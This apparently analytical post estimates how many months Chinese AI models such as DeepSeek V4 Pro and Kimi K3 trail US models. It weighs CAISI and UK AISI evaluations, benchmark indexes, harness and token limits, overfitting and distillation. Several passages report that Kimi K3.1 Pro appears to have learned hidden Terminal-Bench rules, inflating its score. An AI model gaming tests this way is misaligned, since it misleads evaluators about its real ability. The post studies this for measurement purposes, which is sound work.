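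K3's position on CAISI's chart of cyber ability is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while theirs are based on several tests. UK AISI and CAISI say they could run only some tests because of how K3 was hosted.

### Why hacking may be a special case

The Decoder suggests that K3's gap in hacking could come from distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so training data collected from its models would contain little of that material. K3 could then acquire the coding ability of Anthropic's models without their hacking ability.

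The institutes tested the US models with those blocks switched off, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers, including any competitor copying the outputs, could hardly access. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on an allegation that the cyber scores can't confirm. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into its model's hacking ability.

Developers can also raise or lower this ability on purpose. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. By contrast, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks. A low cyber score for K3.1 Pro would therefore be weak evidence of Moonshot's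 general progress, and Z.ai's claim needs an independent test.

This matters for the V4 Pro result because cybersecurity counts for a fifth of the overall score. A model trained on everything except hacking would appear further behind on CAISI's scale, even though its public scores in other domains would still be accurate.

### Criticisms of the V4 Pro evaluation

Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench results. The tasks are useful because they are secret, but this also prevents other researchers from looking for faulty tests or instructions that favour certain models. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, but its GLM-5.2 assessment in July still gave only a short paragraph.

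The ARC-AGI-2 scores are easier to check, since ARC Prize runs the same puzzles. Brand and Lambert note that CAISI calculated its scores differently from the public leaderboard. The difference probably didn't hurt V4 Pro in particular, because it seems to lower US models' scores too. CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are each about 6 points below those in the public list cited in the previous section.

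CAISI is also an interested party. When it published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they clearly showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and NIST's announcement refers to Chinese models as "adversary AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's result with an independent index that shows a fairly steady gap.

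Judging by its published results, CAISI doesn't seem to have set out to make Chinese models look bad. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and it put GLM-5.2's hacking ability only four months behind. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, got the same four months from its short tasks. Selective publication is harder to rule out. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the results then "languish[ed] internally". The official complains of delay rather than bias, but outsiders can't tell what else has gone unpublished.

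CAISI's main answer to charges of cherry-picking is that it chose its test suite before it saw any results. That answers the charge for the overall score, which uses all nine tests, but not for the chart that compares DeepSeek's account with CAISI's. Half of that chart shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, on which V4 Pro is roughly level with US models. The other half shows only the tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. Someone who sees the chart without the full table could miss that V4 Pro also matches Opus 4.6 on six tests in CAISI's suite.

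Brand's most substantial objection is to the harness. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools until it finishes or runs out of tokens. Developers train their models to work in richer software such as Claude Code, so Brand and Lambert argue that a fair comparison would give each model the harness and prompts that suit it best. As an example of what simple set-ups miss, they mention the porting of Bun, a JavaScript tool, from one language to another, which involved a million lines of changes.

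A poor harness can lower scores, as GPT-5.2's results in two harnesses on SWE-Bench ProMax showed. But GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench in the same simple agent, so the harness doesn't make porting impossible. GPT-5.4 mini, also from OpenAI, scored only 41%. The harness presumably suits both models about equally well, so most of the 37-point difference must come from ability. Ability could also explain most of V4 Pro's shortfall, though only a run in its preferred harness would show how many points it loses in the simple agent.

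The token budget may be a bigger handicap for Chinese models, which tend to use more steps and tokens. CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, where

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Output tokens count most toward the budget, so a model that reasons at length uses it up sooner. Equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. According to UK AISI, a network-attack run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the companies' advertised prices, so the same money would let V4 Pro work for far longer. If CAISI published how often each model ran out of tokens, it would be easier to tell whether V4 Pro failed because of the limit or would have failed anyway.

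The prompt also affects scores, even on simple questions. To its credit, CAISI used the prompt Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. This drop is larger than most of the differences between leading models on those tests.

V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is less certain than one from a full run, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to estimate the rest. IRT can allow for the skipped challenges being harder or easier than average, but neither report gives a margin of error for the result. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6 at 46%, it would still trail Opus 4.6 overall, but the weighted gap would shrink from 7.7 points to 4.9. UK AISI's short tasks suggest that there is a real gap, because V4 Pro performed level with the older Opus 4.5 on them.

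Hosting errors are the least convincing explanation for the low scores, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond and Z.ai's result for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026. It also ran GLM-5.2 in the same compressed number format that Z.ai appears to use for its customers.

Brand and his co-author at *Interconnects*, Nathan Lambert, disagree about how far the best open models trail the closed ones. Brand thinks the gap is smaller than CAISI's score suggests. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the gap is larger than Brand does.

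CAISI could answer part of the question by publishing a random half of PortBench and keeping the other half secret. The halves would be about equally hard, so if a later model scored higher on the published half, the gap would directly measure overfitting. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a good first model to test because there are signs that it learned hidden test rules, but neither institute appears to have published an evaluation of it, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1.

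## How far held-out results change the lag in months

In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier, while Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only four months behind. Overfitting to public tests probably doesn't explain this difference. Epoch AI relies largely on public tests and CAISI used some unpublished ones, but Epoch AI's index gives V4 Pro nearly the same lag as CAISI does. In Epoch AI's later table of scores, V4 Pro has 149.2 points. The first US model to reach that level was GPT-5, at 150.0, which came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro. CAISI also matched V4 Pro with GPT-5. GLM-5.2 is about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index and six by CAISI's estimate.

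The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for V4 Pro's score is consistent with a lag of about five to ten months. Even so, CAISI's use of unpublished tests doesn't seem to have produced a longer lag than an index of mostly public tests would. The four-month figure is lower partly because it describes the best open models, and V4 Pro wasn't one of them. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, which puts it five months behind.

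### Published estimates

The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI refits its index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, so an open model can be a few points behind and still count as level. The average gap from January to May 2026 was 8 points. At 14 points a year, that corresponds to a lag of almost seven months.

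Two of Epoch AI's estimates for 2023–2025 also differ, although they use the same index. Epoch AI put open models three months behind closed ones and Chinese models seven months behind US ones. For the second estimate, it counted two models as level only if they were within one point of each other. Some of the difference is real, since Chinese open models trailed by noticeably more than open models in general until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, according to *How far behind are open models?*

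Artificial Analysis's index gives shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. That lag is half the one on Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Period | Tests | When a model counts as level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open against closed | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI's index, partly private | The older model isn't significantly better | 4 months |
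| Epoch AI, stricter rule | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI's index, partly private | It scores strictly higher | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, China against US | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI's index, partly private | The scores are within 1 point | 7 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | It scores at least as high | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Both cross the same score threshold | 4–6 months |
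| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Both cross the same score threshold | 8–10 months |

### How the two indexes work

Epoch AI applies the IRT formula from the first section to whole benchmarks and adds a slope:

expected score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

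Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* says that the index draws on more than 45 benchmarks. Some results come from developers' reports, but Epoch AI also collects scores from independent leaderboards and runs some tests itself, including FrontierMath. Most FrontierMath problems are private, so the index already includes some held-out results. When scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Kimi K3 in July 2026, two of the nine results used came from FrontierMath.

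Held-out results can have a disproportionate influence on the fit when scores on those tests rise steeply with capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on the private FrontierMath problems and GPT-5 mini scored 19%, though they differ by only about 3 points on the capability index. If a model's capability estimate were a few points too high, its actual FrontierMath score would therefore fall far below the predicted one.

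The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of about ten tests, including the public benchmarks GPQA and Terminal-Bench, on a scale from 0 to 100. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight. If a model's score is 20 points too high on a test with a tenth of the weight, its index score rises by 2 points.

scaling01 objects that such an average takes no account of how difficult each test is or how well it separates models. On the other hand, it is easy to see which tests are responsible for a high score. In Epoch AI's index, the set of results can vary between models, so a change in coverage can move a score.

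### Kimi K3's different lags

Estimates of the lag can differ widely for a single model, such as Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, thought K3 had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind. The article's headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, so Moonshot's account implies a lag of about 1.2 months.

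The table includes the K3 results from earlier sections that can be converted into a lag. The lag on each test is the time between K3 and the first US model that scored higher.

| Test | Access to the test | First US model ahead of K3 | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | Users' own requests | None | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase | Private | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Mixed | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 1.2 months |
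| Epoch AI's index | Mixed | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025, or an earlier model | At least 7 months |

K3 had both some of its shortest and some of its longest lags on private tests. On AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of realistic office tasks with deliverables such as spreadsheets, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574. Under the usual Elo formula, a grader should prefer Fable 5's work only about 54% of the time. K3's result is hard to explain by memorisation, though it needed nearly an hour per task and cost more than Claude Opus 4.8.

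The type of task seems to matter more than whether the test is secret. Of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks, 24 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered cybersecurity or long documents. scaling01 also found no serious mathematics test among them. K3 did well in the areas Moonshot chose to report and worse on FrontierMath and hacking. Lags were also longer on some of Epoch AI's other tests, such as reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, where open models were about seven months behind.

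scaling01 gives K3's lag as 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4–5.3 months on the preliminary version of Epoch AI's. The lower figure in each range measures back to the US model just above K3, and the higher figure to the one just below. Epoch AI's official score for K3 is 157.3, nearly two points higher than the preliminary 155.5. This leaves the range unchanged, because K3 is still between GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. But the official score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, which allows a lag of anything from 2.8 to 7.1 months.

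The two indexes rate K3 more similarly than these lags suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, about level with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI puts it within 1.4 points of both. The lags differ mostly because Epoch AI scores an older US model, GPT-5.4 Pro (an expensive version of GPT-5.4), slightly above K3. Without the Pro models, the first US model ahead of K3 would be GPT-5.5, and K3's lag on Epoch AI's index would fall from 4.4 months to 2.8.

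scaling01 also used the scores of other models to predict K3's position on Epoch AI's index from its Artificial Analysis score. The prediction was 158.3, only one point above the official score and well within the margin of error. K3 therefore doesn't seem to have an unusually high Artificial Analysis score for a model of its capability. This doesn't rule out overfitting, since the two indexes share some tests.

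Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro yet. Franzen reported in October that K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra came out in September, so K3.1 Pro's lag on that index is probably less than two months. K3.1 Pro's score isn't directly comparable with K3's original 57, because Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists K3 at 44 on a later version of the index.

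K3.1 Pro appears to have learned hidden Terminal-Bench rules, but this probably has little effect on the lag. In the worst case considered earlier, those rules added about 15 points to its Terminal-Bench score. If the test makes up a tenth of the index, that would add 1.5 points to K3.1 Pro's index score. US index scores rose from 51 for GPT-5.4 to 60 for Fable 5 in about three months, so at that rate 1.5 points would make the lag look about two weeks shorter. The effect would be larger if K3.1 Pro had learned the rules of several other tests too.

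### Converting inflated scores into months

By the formula in the first section, overfitting hides (c − u) / b years of lag, where c − u is the extra inflation of the Chinese model's score and b is the frontier's annual gain. At a round 15 points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's current estimate,

2.5 points / 15 points a year = 2 months

5 points / 15 points a year = 4 months

Overfitting would therefore have to add 5 more points to Chinese scores than to US ones to make a true lag of eight months appear as a published lag of four. That is a large difference, since a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

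Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that frontier AI capabilities began improving 90% faster in April 2024. At the earlier pace, 2.5 points would have hidden nearly four months of lag.

The formula assumes steady progress, but the frontier rises in steps. For different amounts of extra inflation, the table shows the first US model to score at least as high as K3's official score minus that amount.

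| Extra inflation removed | K3's corrected score | First US model to reach it | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 1 point | 156.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 2.5 points | 154.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.1 months |
| 5 points | 152.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.9 months |

Removing one point doesn't change the lag, but removing 2.5 points adds almost three months. Removing another 2.5 points adds less than one month, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro came out so close together. A small amount of overfitting could therefore change one model's lag a lot or not at all, so the average over many models is more reliable.

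The held-out tests in the index also limit the effect of overfitting. K3's preliminary score is based on nine results, two of them from FrontierMath. If all nine had equal weight and only the other seven were inflated, each of those seven would have to be inflated by the equivalent of 6.4 index points to raise the score by 5. The required inflation could be larger, because FrontierMath is a steep test with more influence than most.

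### Whether the measured drops are large enough

The drops in earlier sections are in percentage points on individual benchmarks, not index points. Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough conversion. GPT-5.5 is 9.3 index points above GPT-5.4 mini, and it scored 9.6 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 46 higher on DeepSWE. One index point therefore corresponds to about 1 percentage point on SWE-bench Verified and 5 on DeepSWE.

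On a test like SWE-bench Verified, where strong models have similar scores, an extra drop of only 2.6 percentage points would correspond to 2.5 index points. The extra drop on SWE-rebench's newer bugs was near zero, but that estimate could be off by several points. In the AIME comparisons, it was about 1 or 6 points, depending on who ran the newer exam. Neither result establishes or rules out inflation large enough to hide two months of lag.

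DeepSWE gave the largest extra drop, at 16 percentage points. If overfitting caused all of it, and affected the rest of the index equally, it would amount to just over 3 index points, or nearly three months. That is unlikely, since Google's models lost more than the Chinese ones. The drops on *MaxxBench* can't be converted into months without a US model for comparison.

Inflation of 5 index points would be easier to detect because it would cause an extra drop of about 5 percentage points on every test like SWE-bench Verified and 25 on every test like DeepSWE. K3 should also have scored lower on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones, but it scored slightly higher.

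gleech suggests that Chinese models may do less well on unseen tasks, and mentions an 8-point fall on fresh data for Yi, an early model from the Chinese company 01.AI. But one old model isn't much of a guide to the lag in 2026.

### The longer lag on private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which is the strongest argument for a much longer true lag. Inflating scores by an extra 5 index points would produce a difference of that size. The post uses about 110 comparisons, and its recent results are nearly the same when it includes only Chinese open models. It suggests that developers have trained towards public tests or failed to filter them out of the training data.

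However, the private and public benchmarks cover different skills. The private set has FrontierMath, METR's long tasks and both early versions of ARC-AGI. The public set has many exam-style tests, such as MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA. All three benchmarks in the post's "reasoning" category are private, so for reasoning, the post can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of the skill tested. A model with no overfitting could have a longer lag on the private set because it was worse at unfamiliar puzzles.

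According to the post, hosting faults and US companies' greater exposure to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI may exaggerate the lag on private tests. Many of the older public-test scores come from developers, which could make the lag on public tests look too short.

Missing results can also affect the measured lag, because if a benchmark didn't test an important model, the wrong model may appear to be the first to cross a threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which comparisons to accept, and the post's writers reversed some of its exclusions. In the comments, a reader asked how an official ARC-AGI-2 score of about 40% for V4 Pro would affect the result. One of the writers agreed that it would add lags of about five months at some thresholds and eight or nine at others, and said that more scores like that could change the result.

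Except on FrontierMath, later scores suggest a shorter lag on private tests. Most Chinese models since July 2026 have trailed by five to seven months on ARC-AGI-2, and K3 trailed by just over one month on AA-Briefcase. The post's private-test lag may describe early 2026 fairly well, but adding four months to every public-test lag would be a mistake.

### Release dates and unreleased US models

The timing of releases can change the lag as much as substantial overfitting can. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7 Max, at 153.6 points. The first US model to reach that level was GPT-5.2 Pro, seven months earlier. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.4 months, without any model having become less overfitted.

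scaling01 tries to smooth out these jumps by fitting a trend line to each country's best models. The lag is then 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on the preliminary version of Epoch AI's, both longer than K3's individual lag. The trend lines are less sensitive to one release, but they could also hide a real change in pace.

US companies also hold some models back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access to it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers couldn't evaluate its successor, Mythos 5, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. Anthropic planned to open Mythos 5 to more users through a trusted-access programme.

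Whether including Mythos Preview changes K3's lag depends on the index. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. That wouldn't change K3's lag there, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level in March. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first US model ahead of K3 came out in June. If Mythos Preview would have scored above 57, which seems likely for a model about as strong as Fable 5, K3's lag on that index would rise from 1.2 months to 3.3, with no overfitting involved.

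Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. Counting from that date would add more than another month to the lag, but a fair comparison would also need the date Moonshot's employees first used K3.

A lag measured by looking back at past models also doesn't show when Chinese models will catch up with the newest US ones. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, eleven months after that model was announced. The projection assumes the earlier trend continues, so a few unusually strong or weak releases could change it considerably.

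### Distillation

Distillation could shorten China's lag on some skills more than on others. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation to Chinese companies, though outsiders don't know how much it helped those companies. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that Claude outputs, probably mostly from Fable, explain part of K3's performance but far from all of it.

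The release dates suggest that Fable 5 played a limited role in K3's training. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so Moonshot could probably have used its outputs only late in training. The Decoder reports that K3 also beat Fable 5 on Code Arena's web design ranking, by 1,679 to 1,631. At those ratings, voters should prefer K3's work about 57% of the time, which simple copying of Fable 5 wouldn't explain.

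Distillation differs from overfitting because a model that learns web design from another model's outputs should also do well on web pages it hasn't seen. But an index that mostly tests the copied skills would make the two models look closer in overall ability than they are. This could help explain K3's short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

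K3's weaker results in hacking and advanced mathematics fit this explanation, but Moonshot may just have put more work into coding. Anthropic's safeguards may limit copying in science as well as in hacking. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, about 8% of the answers came from Opus 4.8 instead, mostly on science questions. A company collecting Fable's outputs would therefore have received the older model's answers to some of its science questions.

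scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index, even after an adjustment for the fact that gains are harder near the top of the scale. Distillation could cause this, but so could training towards well-known tests, and catching up may simply be easier than leading. scaling01 also picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which would make progress look unusually quick.

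A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare them on skills the outputs covered and skills they didn't. If the copy trained on those outputs improved only on the covered skills, distillation would be a good explanation for narrow abilities. A drop on new tasks within the covered skills would point to overfitting instead.
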